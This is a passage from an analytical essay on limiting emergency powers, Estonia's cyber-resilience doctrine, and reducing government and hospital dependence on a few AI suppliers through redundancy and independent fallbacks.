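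In the United States, the requirement for a large majority helps the president keep emergency powers. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions, and his opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the vetoes. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want emergency powers to expire quickly unless Congress approves them, and want courts to examine them more closely.

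Requiring large majorities to extend emergency powers doesn't help much against a leader who already dominates the legislature. El Salvador's Assembly approved the first state of exception in March 2022 with 67 of 84 votes, one fewer than Ackerman's proposal would require at the fourth vote. But after the 2024 election, Bukele's party alone held 54 of 60 seats, and he had already replaced the judges who might have enforced such a rule.

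How a legislature counts absent members can matter too. Hitler's Enabling Act won 83 per cent of the votes cast in 1933, but only about 69 per cent of all members voted for it. An 80 per cent threshold would have stopped it only if absent and imprisoned members had counted as voting no. Even then, Hitler's paramilitaries might not have accepted the result.

### Preparing the state

Estonia has planned for years how to keep its government running during cyberattacks. In 2007, attackers disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites. The country remained a democracy, although those attacks were crude by today's standards. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a national doctrine for making attacks "non-decisive", so that they cause damage without paralysing the country.

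The doctrine begins with a "Minimum Viable State", meaning the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. Officials choose these functions in advance and rehearse a fallback for each. A pension office, for example, could keep last month's payment list offline and, if its systems failed, pay everyone the same amount again. People who still get their pensions and can call an ambulance have less reason to want a ruler with unlimited powers.

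Raieste and colleagues also want defenders to have legal authority to act within hours, because attackers now exploit new flaws quickly. The average time between the announcement of a widely exploited flaw and its first use fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Parliament would grant this authority in advance, and others could review its use afterwards. Regulators could also suspend an unsafe service. Such powers could be abused, and the people recommending them have a stake in them. Several run agencies or government departments responsible for cyber defence, and two work for Nortal, a company that builds digital systems for governments.

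The last part of the doctrine is "Tell the truth first". Raieste and colleagues think that attackers often want to make a country look broken to its own citizens, and that a government can prevent this by disclosing incidents before rumours spread. Openness could also make it harder to use an attack as a pretext, because citizens would be used to seeing evidence. But a leader could still lie. In the US draft plan that Matthews describes, the FBI would lead the investigation of a major attack and intelligence officials would analyse the threat, and all of them answer to the president, so an opposition-led committee like Ackerman's would need to see the technical evidence too.

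Estonia is also preparing in case it loses its territory. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026) describes a "digital twin" of the state's systems, which would let the government keep working from abroad.

### More than one protector

AI could make fallbacks harder to maintain. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that American power, transport and communications systems are coming to depend on AI from a handful of companies. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. They compare this growing dependence to the way utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which created security problems they still have. They think operators should build in resilience now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

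A government can reduce its dependence on any one technology company by using several suppliers. *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers promised on 6 November to rely less on a few technology companies. Suppose a hospital uses three suppliers, each unavailable 2 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are unavailable only 0.0008 per cent of the time, or about four minutes a year. But if they share a cloud provider that fails 1 per cent of the time, the hospital loses all its suppliers for more than three and a half days a year, however many it has.

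Suppliers also have to be politically independent of one another. Three American companies would offer no more protection than one if the US government decided who could use their models, as it briefly did in June. A European government might therefore want a supplier outside the United States, and an open-weight model on its own computers in case every supplier refused to serve it.

A small hospital can't afford three full services. It could pay for one and keep a standby contract with another, but its staff would need to practise switching between them. Otherwise, during an attack, the managers could still have to accept whatever their main supplier demanded.
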